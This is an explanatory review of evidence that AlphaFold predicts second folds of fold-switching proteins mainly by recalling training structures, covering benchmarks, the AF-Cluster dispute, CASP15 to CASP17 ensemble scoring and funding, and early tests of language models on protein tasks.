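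Blinding cannot fix this, because it does not change how many answers count as correct. Adding more targets of the same kind would not help much, since fold switchers would still make up only a few percent of the average. If the organizers reported the fold switchers separately and required both folds, the program in the example would score 0 out of 5. CASP added a category for proteins with several shapes in its next round, CASP15, according to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025).

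### A benchmark of 92 fold switchers

Testing whether AlphaFold predicts second folds requires proteins for which laboratories have determined both folds. Lauren Porter's group at the US National Library of Medicine had a collection of 92 such proteins, each with a documented function and trigger for both shapes. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested several versions of AlphaFold on these proteins.

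The test was retrospective, and AlphaFold had probably trained on most of the answers. DeepMind has not released AlphaFold 2's training set, but the training set of OpenFold, an open program with the same architecture and similar accuracy, included all 92 pairs of structures. About 85% of the pairs were probably also in the training set of AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version. A program could therefore score well just by reproducing structures from its training set, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

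Chakravarty and colleagues measured accuracy with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. If a protein has L amino acids, and dᵢ is the distance in ångströms between amino acid i in the model and in the experimental structure, then

TM-score = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), with d₀ = 1.24 ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

A program tries many ways of laying one structure over the other and keeps the highest score. An amino acid in exactly the right place adds 1/L to the score, and one that is d₀ away adds half as much. For a protein of 100 amino acids, d₀ is about 3.7 Å. d₀ grows with chain length, which makes scores for short and long proteins easier to compare.

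A model matched a fold if the part of the protein that switches had a TM-score above 0.6. If the whole protein were scored instead, a model of KaiB could pass even with the switching part completely wrong, because 68 of KaiB's 108 amino acids do not change, and having those in place would give a score of at least 68/108, or 0.63. Lee and Porter found this problem in the published tests of SimpleFold, a 2025 program from Apple, whose developers had scored whole proteins. A closer look showed that SimpleFold missed the second folds of KaiB and Mad2, a human protein that helps control cell division.

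To succeed on a protein, a method had to produce at least one matching model for each of the protein's two folds. The table shows the results for the 92 proteins.

| Method | How it differs from a standard run | Both folds found |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2.3.1 | Standard run, with and without templates | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, multimer version | Can include partner proteins | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Can include DNA, RNA and other partners | 7 |
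| SPEACH_AF | Blanks out selected columns of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-Cluster | Runs groups of similar sequences separately | 18 |
| All methods together | More than 280,000 models | 32 |

A lack of information about binding partners does not explain most of AlphaFold's failures. Many proteins switch folds when they bind a partner, but even with the partners supplied, the multimer version and AlphaFold 3 together found both folds for only nine proteins. Other AlphaFold 2 methods found both folds for seven of those nine from the single chain. A shortage of evolutionary information does not explain most of the failures either. For 56 of the proteins, an earlier analysis had found pairs of positions that vary together in a way specific to each fold, yet AlphaFold 2 failed to predict both folds for 35 of these proteins.

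The total of 32 out of 92 is generous, because a protein counted as a success if even one model among thousands was correct. A biologist who did not know the answer would have to pick out that model, most likely using pLDDT, AlphaFold's estimate of its own accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. About 30% of all AF-Cluster models matched neither known fold, but among the models ranked highest by pLDDT, nearly 70% matched neither. AF-Cluster produced the less common fold for 18 proteins, but its high-confidence models included that fold for only 7 of them. Chakravarty and colleagues also gave AlphaFold 2 both folds of 76 proteins as templates, without an alignment. It rated the more stable fold higher half the time, which is no better than chance.

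A model that matches neither known fold may still be correct, since the protein may have a third shape that nobody has measured. A benchmark with two reference answers can therefore mark a correct model wrong, though the problem is smaller than in a contest with one. Chakravarty and colleagues could test this possibility for PimA, an enzyme of the tuberculosis bacterium, because experiments had revealed two intermediate states besides its two stable folds. None of about 1,400 AF-Cluster models resembled either intermediate, and about 53% resembled none of the four states. The result covers only one protein, but it gives little support to the idea that the unmatched models show real intermediates.

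### Seven proteins outside the training data

Chakravarty and colleagues then made about 280,000 more models of seven proteins whose alternative structures could not have been in AlphaFold's training data. AlphaFold predicted the alternative fold of one of the seven.

Five of the seven were distant relatives of *E. coli* RfaH that experiments had shown to switch. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predicted the helical form for only one of them, the one whose switching domain was most similar to that of *E. coli* RfaH. AF-Cluster produced both forms for four of the five, but its confidence in the helical models was 50 or less. It also produced helical models for two relatives that do not switch, so a biologist could not have used it to tell which relatives switch.

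The sixth was Sa1, a designed protein that changes fold with temperature. Nearly 99% of 2,555 models had one of its folds, and none had the other. The seventh was BCCIPα, a human protein that is 80% identical in sequence to BCCIPβ but has an entirely different structure. Over half of 3,755 models had the structure of BCCIPβ, which was probably in the training data, and none had the correct structure. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) describes a similar error with the precursor of interleukin-18, an immune protein. AlphaFold 2 and 3 both confidently gave the precursor the structure of the mature protein, more than 12 Å from the precursor's experimental structure.

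AlphaFold's success rates of 35% inside the training data and 14% outside it come from too few proteins to show that it memorized its successes. The 95% Wilson interval for 32 out of 92 is about 0.26 to 0.45, and for 1 out of 7 it is about 0.03 to 0.51, which contains the whole of the first interval. A method with a true success rate of 35% would get one or none of seven right about 24% of the time. Five of the seven are also relatives of a single protein, and nobody has shown that one of the seven, BCCIPα, switches folds at all. More sampling can change the count too. Chakravarty and colleagues mention that another method, AFsample2, predicted the missing fold of Sa1, but they point out that a related sequence with that fold was probably in the training set.

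### Evidence for memorization

The case for memorization therefore depends on how AlphaFold 2 makes its predictions. On the first pass, a part of the network called the Evoformer looks for positions in the alignment that vary together and builds a table of estimated distances. The structure module then turns the table into a three-dimensional model. The network can feed this model back in and repeat the process, which is called recycling. A first-pass prediction reflects the alignment most directly because no earlier model has influenced it.

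Chakravarty and colleagues tried this with RfaH, using ColabFold, a faster implementation of AlphaFold 2. On the first pass, the predicted C-terminal domain was a sheet, matching the evolutionary signal in the alignment. Over the next two passes, it turned into helices. ColabFold draws a new sample of sequences for each pass, but this didn't explain the change, because every sample gave the sheet when the researchers ran it separately through a single pass. Something other than the alignment had produced the helices, and the obvious candidate was the helical structure of RfaH in the training data.

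They also removed the alignment altogether. With only one sequence there are no columns to compare, so the network has to rely on what it learned in training. It predicted helices for the isolated C-terminal domain of RfaH in all 25 models, although the real domain folds into a sheet when it is alone. XCL1, also called lymphotactin, is an immune protein that can be a single chain or a pair. None of the tested methods predicted the paired form from an alignment, but AlphaFold 2 predicted it from the sequence alone, in a single pass.

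These tests are more persuasive than the success rates, but other explanations are possible. In the full protein, the helices of RfaH are stable because they touch the first domain. A network that had learned general rules of folding might start with the sheet and change to helices once it had placed the first domain. Likewise, a network might predict a structure from a single sequence because it had learned which sequences tend to form helices, without having stored that structure. Separating these explanations requires a network that has never trained on the second fold.

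### CFold, a network without the second folds

Bryant and Noé (2024), in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, built such a network, called CFold. It has AlphaFold 2's architecture, but they trained it on a version of the archive without alternative conformations and used the withheld structures as test answers. CFold predicted 57% of them correctly. Most of these successes involved small or moderate changes, such as two domains moving against each other, and CFold usually failed when the change was large.

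A network can evidently predict some shapes it did not train on. Lee and Porter explain the difference in terms of contacts. When two rigid domains move, most amino acids that were in contact stay in contact, so one table of distances roughly fits both shapes. When KaiB or RfaH switches folds, many contacts change, so no single table fits both.

CFold also helps explain why AlphaFold 2 predicts the helical form of RfaH. CFold's training set contained the sheet form but not the helical one. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter report that CFold predicted the sheet with high confidence from the same alignment that leads AlphaFold 2 to predict the helices. If AlphaFold 2's prediction came from general rules about how the domains pack together, CFold might have predicted the helices too. The comparison suggests that AlphaFold 2's prediction came from its training data instead.

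CFold's result for RfaH makes the single-sequence test look weaker. Lee and Porter report that CFold also predicts a helical bundle from the sequence of RfaH's C-terminal domain alone, even though it never trained on that structure. They argue from this that the prediction does not depend on evolutionary signals, but the result also means that a network can make the prediction without having memorized RfaH's helical form. The XCL1 result does not have this problem, though Lee and Porter do not report running the same test on it with CFold.

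Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold-switched conformations*, tested CFold on eight fold switchers from six families. According to the preprint, they made between 1,300 and 4,400 models of each protein, and CFold predicted only one alternative fold outside its training set accurately and with high confidence. It gave higher confidence to some structures that disagreed with experiment. CFold predicted the more common folds of several of these proteins from full alignments, so a general lack of skill does not explain its failures. However, it trained on fewer structures than AlphaFold 2, which may have weakened it on difficult cases.

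### The dispute over AF-Cluster

AF-Cluster, the most successful method in the benchmark, came from a group that interprets AlphaFold 2 differently. Wayment-Steele and colleagues began with KaiB, a protein with two folds. In its standard mode, AlphaFold 2 predicted the less stable fold. It predicted the more stable fold when the alignment contained only the 50 most similar sequences, but returned to the less stable one with the 100 most similar. The group proposed that different branches of the KaiB family carry signals for different folds, and that the stronger signal masks the weaker one in a full alignment.

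AF-Cluster therefore sorts the sequences into groups by similarity and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group. For KaiB, this gave confident models within 3 Å of both experimental structures. Random samples of ten sequences came that close to the more stable fold only once in 500 attempts, and random samples of 100 never did. Wayment-Steele and colleagues also found signals for both folds when they gave the groups to MSA Transformer, a separate network that learns from alignments without training on structures. AF-Cluster also predicted both folds of RfaH and Mad2. It failed on three other proteins, whose second fold forms only when several copies of the chain join together.

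They then tested two predictions in the laboratory. AF-Cluster predicted that a little-studied variant of KaiB would favor the opposite fold from its close relatives. Nuclear magnetic resonance confirmed this, and the measured structure was within about 1.9 Å of the prediction. The group also used the method to choose three mutations that should switch another KaiB protein to its other fold. The mutations raised the share of molecules in the less stable fold from 11% to 86%. These tests were prospective, but the archive already contained both KaiB folds. The tests show that the method can predict which of two known folds a new sequence favors, but leave open whether it can find an unknown one.

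Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) raised several objections in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*. If the grouping separates the signals, it should work better than random sampling. But in AF-Cluster's own published data on RfaH, 4% of models from groups of similar sequences (10 of 250) were accurate and reasonably confident, compared with 24% of models from random samples (5 of 21). When they used MSA Transformer to analyze the group that had produced the most confident helical model of RfaH, they found weak contacts specific to the sheet form and none specific to the helical form. AF-Cluster also predicted both folds for two KaiB proteins that have only one: the variant tested in the original study and a version with five mutations that lock it into one fold.

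As an alternative, Schafer and colleagues proposed CF-random, which gives AlphaFold 2 small random samples of the alignment. Its predictions matched the experimental structures of KaiB, RfaH and Mad2 more closely than AF-Cluster's did, and it needed only one or two runs per protein instead of 95 to 329. It also correctly predicted a single fold for the natural KaiB variant, but it made the same mistake as AF-Cluster on the mutated one. The RfaH comparison uses only 21 random models of one protein, which are not independent, but it still undermines the claim that careful grouping is necessary.

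Wayment-Steele and three colleagues replied in *Does Sequence Clustering Confound AlphaFold2?* (2025). As Lee and Porter summarize the reply, 12 of 345 groups of RfaH and Mad2 sequences led AlphaFold 2 to a correct fold at least half the time. The researchers then shuffled the columns of these alignments. *AlphaInterp* (2026) explains that this shuffling rearranges the amino acids within each column independently, which keeps the mix of amino acids at every position but removes the links between positions. After shuffling, AlphaFold 2 predicted the correct folds less often, and Wayment-Steele and her colleagues concluded that it had been using those links.

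Lee and Porter respond that this misses the important question of whether AlphaFold 2 could have predicted the fold without prior knowledge of it. They used CFold to make 100 models from each of the same 12 groups, and none of the 1,200 models agreed with experiment. From one group that supposedly carried signals for RfaH's sheet form, CFold produced eight models with a helical C-terminal domain and none with the correct sheet.

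The two findings are compatible. Links between positions in a small group of sequences may help AlphaFold 2 select one of the folds it trained on, without containing enough information to determine that fold on their own. This would explain why shuffling the columns reduces success and why CFold fails on the same groups, and it would fit the laboratory results for KaiB. The CFold result is not conclusive, since each group has few sequences and CFold may perform worse than AlphaFold 2 on small alignments. But neither side describes a published case in which AF-Cluster found a fold that was absent from the training data and that experiments later confirmed. Wayment-Steele and colleagues did predict a new fold for Mpt53, an enzyme of the tuberculosis bacterium, but they had no experimental structure of it, and the closest match they found in the archive had a similar arrangement of helices and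 strands.

Other groups have since built on both approaches. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2*, repeatedly filter an alignment to isolate sequences that favor one shape, and report confident predictions of alternative shapes. Piomponi, Cazzaniga and Cuturello (2025), in *Evolutionary Constraints Guide AlphaFold2 in Predicting Alternative Conformations*, also look for the sequence patterns behind such predictions. Both papers support the view that the choice of sequences matters. *SF-Cluster* (2026), however, reports that similarity between sequences is a weak predictor of which shape they take, and instead groups them by a predicted measure of local strain in the protein. With that grouping, 39% of models came within 3 Å of the target structure, compared with 29% for AF-Cluster.

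*Evolution-Aware MSA Reasoning for Subsampling via Factor Graphs* (2026) compared the two methods directly, and neither was clearly better. Random sampling produced 27 confident models of RfaH's active form, and AF-Cluster produced 6. For the closed form of Mad2, the counts were 96 and 18. But random sampling produced no models of Mad2's open form, while AF-Cluster produced 6, with low confidence. As of 2026, it is fairly clear that changing the alignment can lead AlphaFold 2 to predict a second fold, and that AF-Cluster's way of changing it is not generally the best. Researchers still disagree about how much AlphaFold 2's predictions depend on the alignment and how much on what it learned in training.

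### Mutation tests of AlphaFold 3

A program that had learned the physics of folding should change its prediction when changes to a protein's sequence would destabilize it. *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* (2026) tested this on 200 proteins with AlphaFold 3. The predicted structures stayed largely the same when up to 40% of the amino acids were replaced, even when the replacements should have destabilized the protein. Deleting 10% of the chain also left them largely unchanged. AlphaFold 3's confidence score picked out the most accurate structure at most 35% of the time, and it tracked the quality of similar structures in the training set more closely than the accuracy of the prediction. ESMFold, which predicts structures from a single sequence without an alignment, was more sensitive to mutations.

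The proteins included 15 known fold switchers. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026), a fuller account of the work, describes how the researchers mutated these at the places where earlier experiments had caused a switch. Up to the 40% level, the predictions had an average TM-score of 0.63 against the original prediction, and confidence stayed high. The researchers treat this as little change. But 0.63 is barely above the 0.6 threshold that Chakravarty and colleagues used for a rough match, so some of the predictions could have changed a good deal. The result is clearer for the 200 proteins as a whole than for the fold switchers.

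AlphaFold 3 also receives an alignment, and a search with a mutated sequence may still find the protein's natural relatives. Part of the input could then stay much the same, making the prediction less sensitive to mutations even without any memorized structure. In either case, someone designing a new protein cannot rely on a confident prediction to show that the altered chain will fold.

Other work shows that a few well-chosen mutations can strongly affect AlphaFold 2's predictions, as with the three in KaiB. *Computational and experimental assessment of key interdomain residues* (2025), a study of RfaH, cites two more groups that switched the predicted fold of a few fold-switching proteins by mutating selected positions. Wayment-Steele and colleagues tested 12 variants of a pair of small domains in which researchers had engineered a switch with point mutations. AF-Cluster predicted the more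 stable fold for 10 of them, and standard AlphaFold 2 for 8.

In *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box*, Clore, Thole and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. For some fold switchers, they could reproduce AlphaFold's choice between the two folds with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of the sequence and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Lee and Porter report that the decisive patterns involve only one to three amino acids. Mutating those flips the prediction in AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, so most other mutations could leave it unchanged. Some of these mutations also switch the fold of the real protein, while others only cause AlphaFold to predict the wrong structure.

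## CASP15 to CASP17: harder targets and several answers per target

For its first 14 rounds, CASP largely ignored molecules with more than one shape, because programs could not yet predict a single shape reliably. Once AlphaFold 2 could do so, the organizers moved the contest towards unsolved problems. In 2022, CASP15 tried out categories for RNA, a chain molecule that can fold much as proteins do, and for ligands, the small molecules (including many drugs) that bind to proteins. It also introduced a category for ensembles, the sets of shapes that one molecule can take.

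By 2024, the contest had nine broad categories, which Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*. The table compares the main ones with those CASP (2026) announced for CASP17.

| Category | CASP15 and CASP16 | CASP17 |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | All kinds | Only difficult ones |
| Protein complexes | All kinds | Difficult ones; separate category for immune complexes |
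| RNA and DNA | RNA from 2022, DNA from 2024 | Mainly those without known relatives |
| Ligands | Position from 2022, binding strength from 2024 | Wider range of proteins and ligands |
| Ensembles | Nine targets, then ten | Expanded |
| Estimating the accuracy of other groups' models | Single proteins and complexes | Complexes only |

In CASP17, the organizers dropped the task of estimating the accuracy of other groups' single-protein models, because the groups that build these models now estimate their accuracy reliably themselves. For CASP16, the organizers cut the number of scoring tools from more than 30 to 20, removing those that assessors rarely used or that were too coarse for models as accurate as current ones.

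The CASP16 organizers also made the prediction of protein complexes more realistic. In earlier rounds, they told predictors how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which a biologist often does not know. In CASP16, they first released 30 of the 40 protein complexes without this information and supplied it two weeks later. For about 70% of targets, many groups worked out the right numbers, usually from related complexes.

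### Ensembles in CASP15

*Breaking the conformational ensemble barrier* (Kryshtafovych, Montelione and colleagues, 2023) reports full or partial success on four of the nine ensemble targets in CASP15. The clearest success was on an enzyme made of two identical chains. Changing a single amino acid makes a 20-amino-acid stretch at the end of each chain pack against the other chain instead of its own, which is called a domain swap. Seven laboratories reproduced the swap, in 22 models altogether. The swapped stretch was on average 2.0 Å from its measured position in these models, compared with 30.4 Å in other groups' models. The successful groups all used enhanced sampling: they ran AlphaFold 2 many times with different settings or alignments to get a wider variety of models.

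Other successes were less complete. A transporter that pumps drugs out of cells took one of three shapes, depending on what was bound to it. The organizers released it as five targets, one for the empty protein and one for each of four ligands. More than one group submitted the right shape for each target, but no group did so for all five. No group ranked the right shape first among its five models. Another target was a protein only 48 amino acids long, which had two versions. The best models had a GDT_TS of 90 for one version and 94 for the other, but they came from different groups, and the models that groups had ranked first scored in the 70s.

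For three kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, some shapes were already in the Protein Data Bank and others had only just been determined by a laboratory. The best models typically scored above 95 on the archived shapes, while the best scores on the new ones ranged from the 70s to the mid-80s. Reliance on archived structures could explain this gap, but so could the less precise experimental data behind the new shapes. The successes were also scattered, and no group did well on all the moving parts of the three enzymes.

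No group reproduced an early folding stage of a designed RNA or either form of a protein-RNA complex. Another target, a large molecular machine that processes DNA, has an asymmetric ring of six subunits at its core. Most groups submitted a symmetric ring, so the assessors could not use their models to judge the differences between subunits. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the exercise as a pilot because it had few targets and entrants had little time to prepare.

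### Scoring a prediction against several structures

In both rounds, the organizers usually released each state of a molecule as a separate target and accepted up to five models for each. For some molecules, they released a single target and accepted up to five models in all. For the kinases in CASP15, they asked predictors to cover two or three states within those five. In CASP16, they told predictors that T1249, a virus protein made of three identical chains, had an open and a closed state and asked for models of both, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Predictors therefore often knew how many states to look for. Modeling a known number of states is much easier than discovering from a sequence that a protein has a second shape, as a biologist would need to do to find new fold switchers.

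A computer at the CASP data centre compares every submitted model with every reference structure. Dube, Donald and colleagues, the assessors of the CASP16 ensembles, explain in their slides, *CASP16 Macromolecular Ensembles*, how they combined the results for molecules with two states. They looked for the closest match between any of a group's models and either state, then for the group's best model of the other state. The group's score was the sum

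two-state score = S(m, A) + S(n, B)

where S is usually GDT_TS, m is the model for state A and n is the model for state B. Predictors did not have to guess which state the organizers had labelled "v1", so they lost nothing if they had the right two shapes in the wrong order.

When the two states resemble each other, adding the scores can rank a group that found only one state above a group that found both. Suppose the structures of A and B have a GDT_TS of 60 against each other. A group that submits a perfect model of A for both states gets 100 + 60 = 160, while a group that models both states fairly well, at 78 each, gets 156. If the assessors used the lower of the two scores instead, the first group would get 60 and the second 78, putting the second group ahead.

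Similar states also make it easier to pass a fixed threshold. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*, the published assessment, counts a pair of models as reasonably accurate if both have a TM-score above 0.75. But the open and closed states of T1249 have a TM-score of 0.838 against each other, so a perfect model of one state would pass the threshold for both. The AlphaFold 3 server did better, scoring 0.965 and 0.945 for the two states. For R1203, a piece of RNA from HIV, the two states have a TM-score of 0.575 against each other. The best models scored 0.614 and 0.637, so they were only slightly closer to the right state than the wrong state was.

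Dube and colleagues partly addressed the problem by scoring the moving regions separately. One of their composite scores gives full marks for overall accuracy above 80 and none below it, so the ranking among models above 80 depends on the moving regions. Chakravarty and colleagues did something similar when they scored only the part of a protein that switches folds.

### Ensembles in CASP16

CASP16 released ten ensembles. For five of them, some groups produced reasonably accurate models of both states. But except for one target, predictors generally missed the structural details that distinguish the states, and accuracy was much lower than for targets with a single structure.

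The exception was T1214, a porin, which is a barrel-shaped protein that forms a channel through a bacterial membrane. Strands of the barrel bend inwards to touch the ligand when it binds. Many groups modelled the bound state very well, some without including the ligand. But the structure of the unbound state was already public, so T1214 mainly tested whether groups could predict one new structure. The archive also held distant relatives in the bound state. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organizers' overview of CASP16, reports that T1214 was the only one of the five partial successes with accurate models of a previously unknown state. All five had partial templates in the archive, so the round could not settle the dispute over whether AlphaFold finds second shapes only if it has trained on something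 like them.

The results were weaker for two protein-DNA complexes. Some groups distinguished the protein's V-shaped form from its compact form, but with a GDT_TS of only about 50 to 60 for each. For one entire complex, a leading group had a TM-score of 0.716 for one state and 0.438 for the other.

Ten targets is a small sample, and only six of those that Dube and colleagues presented were separate molecules or complexes with states that clearly differ. Two of the other four were the protein parts of complexes that were also on the list. The two supposed states of the third, a protein called T1294, turned out to be nearly identical. The fourth, an RNA, had the same shape whether it was alone or in a group of four or eight.

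These results do not show whether the field improved, because the two rounds defined success differently and the uncertainty in both success rates is large. Four successes out of nine give a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.19 to 0.73, and five out of ten give about 0.24 to 0.76, so the intervals overlap almost entirely. A target also counted as a success if any group succeeded on it. For T1249, 144 groups submitted 698 models of each state, and a biologist who uses one program cannot expect to do as well as the best of them.

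Some molecules move through a continuous range of shapes rather than having two distinct ones. CASP16 tested this with two protein domains joined by a flexible linker of six amino acids. Predictors could submit up to 1,000 arrangements of the domains, with an estimate of how common each one was. The assessors had no reference structure, so they calculated the X-ray scattering and magnetic resonance data that each submission would produce and compared them with the actual measurements. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both experiments, and those that best fitted the scattering data did not rank high on the magnetic resonance data. A ranking of such predictions therefore depends on which experiment the assessors trust more.

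### The absence of fold switchers

Neither CASP15 nor CASP16 had a target that its assessors described as a fold switcher. Dube and colleagues included fold switching in their list of possible changes but did not assign it to any of the ten CASP16 targets. The targets mostly involved hinges, lids that open and close, and rearrangements of parts. The closest case is the domain swap in CASP15, but its two structures belong to proteins that differ by one amino acid, while a fold switcher takes both shapes with the same sequence.

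The organizers know about these proteins. *Engaging the Community* reports that Lauren Porter and Hannah Wayment-Steele, who disagree about AF-Cluster, both spoke to CASP's interest group on ensembles in 2023–2024. The difficulty is probably a shortage of targets. A blind test requires a laboratory that has determined two folds of one protein and has not published the second, and well-studied fold switchers are rare. The ensemble category has corrected CASP's old rule of one reference structure per target, but it has not yet tested for the failure that Chakravarty and colleagues found.

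### Other results of CASP16

For CASP16, 110 research groups sent in more than 128,000 submissions. For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that no fold was missed in any scoring unit. The median GDT_TS of the best models had passed 90 by 2020. It rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out in between.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this plateau to errors in the experimental structures. The falling number of poor models supports this, because it shows that methods were still improving where they had room to. But the best model scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 units, and 18 of those units came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids. If experimental error were the only limit, it would have to be worse for large proteins. Errors in the predictions may also explain some of the low scores.

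For protein complexes, the main measure is the interface contact score, which compares the contacts between chains in the model with those in the experimental structure. If P is the share of predicted contacts that are real, and R is the share of real contacts that the model includes, then

ICS = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that predicts only a few contacts, all very likely to be correct, has high precision but low recall, so it scores badly. Scores rose sharply from 2020 to 2022, when groups adapted AlphaFold to complexes. The median rose slightly further in 2024, to about 0.8, though the 2024 targets may have been slightly easier.

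Antibody-target complexes remained hard to predict. Proteins that have evolved together often show matching changes across the surface where they meet, and AlphaFold can use these as it uses matching changes within a chain. An antibody and a virus protein have no such shared history. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of all complexes as highly challenging, particularly those with antibodies, and each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. One group combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method that tries out many ways for two proteins to fit together, and it did notably better on antibodies. It still did poorly on three of the eight targets, and it is unclear how much the older method contributed.

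For RNA, neural networks did no better than traditional methods. Almost every model was poor unless the Protein Data Bank contained a related structure to use as a template. Most models had the standard base pairs that hold the double-helical parts of the molecule together, but few had the unusual pairs that help to shape the rest. For one target, the closest model had none of the six unusual pairs in the experimental structure. The organizers attribute the poor results mainly to a shortage of training data, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. If they are right, AlphaFold's success with proteins depended heavily on the large number of protein structures available for training.

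Drug companies supplied more than 200 unpublished protein-ligand complexes, and AlphaFold 3, which the assessors ran as a control, placed about half of the ligands within roughly 1 Å of the measured position. Many of these ligands shared parts with ligands in the archive, so the task was easier than finding a drug for a new protein. Predictions of how strongly the ligands bind were much worse. They were no more accurate on a second attempt, when predictors received the experimental structures, so errors in the predicted structures were evidently not the main obstacle.

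### Choosing among one's own models

A group that generates thousands of models also has to recognize the best one. For CASP16, the MassiveFold team gave the other participants about 8,040 AlphaFold models for many of the targets. The models helped some of the weaker groups but did not generally make predictions more accurate.

The organizers also asked groups to pick the five best models from each of these sets. They measured the loss, the difference in accuracy between the model a group ranked first and the best model in the set. Accuracy on single proteins was measured with LDDT, a score from 0 to 1 that compares distances between nearby atoms. Ranking by AlphaFold 2's own confidence estimates gave a median loss of about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent programs. These figures cover only the 24 targets on which the models differed enough for the choice to matter.

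Choosing among models was harder for the interfaces in complexes. A simple consensus method, which prefers models that resemble the others, had a median loss of about 0.1 on a different scale from 0 to 1, and the best program in the contest did slightly worse. Consensus had also failed in CASP's COVID-19 exercise.

A molecule with several states may not have a single best model. The transporter in CASP15 changes shape when it binds ligands, and AlphaFold 2 had no information about those ligands. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore consider it appropriate that the ligand-bound shapes did not rank first. But a biologist would have had trouble picking out those shapes, as in the benchmark of fold switchers.

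### CASP17

The organizers of the 2026 round mainly wanted to encourage breakthroughs where neural networks had not yet succeeded and where success would have practical value. They made immune complexes a separate category because predicting them had been a major failure in earlier rounds, but two approaches had shown promise. They kept ligands because predictions often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially when few similar structures were available. They sought RNA and DNA targets without known relatives, for which both neural networks and older methods fail.

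The category for difficult proteins covers those in membranes, those with few related sequences and those in assemblies of more than 1,000 amino acids. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that models of membrane proteins were as accurate as models of other proteins, but they had only 15 scoring units from three rounds, so a larger sample would be useful. The ensemble category asked for molecules with several well-determined structures, and for others on which laboratories had only indirect data.

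In its call for targets, CASP told laboratories that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. This makes good use of scarce targets, but a set of proteins chosen because AlphaFold 3 fails on them will make it look worse than it is on ordinary proteins. Another program with the same overall accuracy but different weaknesses would appear to beat it. Average scores from 2026 are therefore not directly comparable with those from earlier rounds, unless the organizers also run old methods on the new targets, as Baker's laboratory did in CASP14.

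Partway through the season, CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups, of which 74 were servers. The results meeting opened in Rome on 30 November 2026, and the organizers had scheduled the assessments for release the day before. That day, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), which reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places, including those for single proteins, immune complexes and estimates of model accuracy. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their models.

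The article gives ranks without scores, and its information came from the supercomputer centre, one of the winners. A first place for immune complexes could mean that the team has largely solved the problem or that it failed slightly less often than the others. We would need the assessors' figures to tell which. The article does not mention ensembles.

### Funding and independence

The US National Institutes of Health had long funded CASP through its National Institute of General Medical Sciences. In July 2025, news reports said that this money had run out and support for the team at the University of California, Davis would end on 8 August. boboviz (2025), a user of the Rosetta@home volunteer computing project's message board, quoted these reports and a later one from the health news outlet STAT, in which John Moult said that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP going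 for about 12 months. He did not disclose the amount. CASP's website still listed the institute as a sponsor in 2026, but this does not show whether the grant had resumed.

DeepMind is a past winner, and most successful entrants now build on its programs. John Jumper, first author of its AlphaFold 2 paper, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. So does David Baker, whose laboratory has also competed. A donor in this position could in principle influence which problems the contest includes, or discourage the organizers from criticizing its work.

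Anonymous entries, independent assessors and published models would make it much harder for a donor to influence the scores. With FrontierMath, by contrast, OpenAI had access to most of the solutions. The choices for CASP17 also don't seem to favour DeepMind, since the organizers looked for proteins on which AlphaFold 3 fails.

The more immediate risk is that the contest could end, because a 12-month gift covers only half of CASP's two-year cycle. Organizers who have to ask a competitor for another gift are also less independent than those with a long-term public grant. Publishing the size and terms of the gift would let outsiders judge how much CASP depends on it.

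## Language models tested on old CASP proteins

AlphaFold and its main competitors are specialist programs trained on proteins. In late 2026, people began to argue that general-purpose language models, which learn mainly from text, might overtake them. Jonathan Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, traces the excitement first to an experiment in inverse folding (finding a sequence that will take a given shape) and then to releases from Anthropic and OpenAI that seemed to show language models could predict structures by themselves. He also cites an outside benchmark that recreated the conditions of the early CASP rounds, on which leading language models beat the best automatic methods of the time.

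OpenAI itself claims less about prediction. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from 24 November 2026, is mainly about designing new proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. The company tested its models on 14 kinds of task, including structure prediction. According to a summary on a Japanese news site, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), the models were weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, and OpenAI warned that memorization may have affected some of the benchmarks.

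The laboratory results are harder to explain by recall. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 small proteins that the models had designed to bind one of five targets, and 35 of them (10.9%) did. Nobody knew beforehand which proteins would bind, although their designs could have included features of known binders. OpenAI used specialist structure-prediction tools to narrow the candidates.

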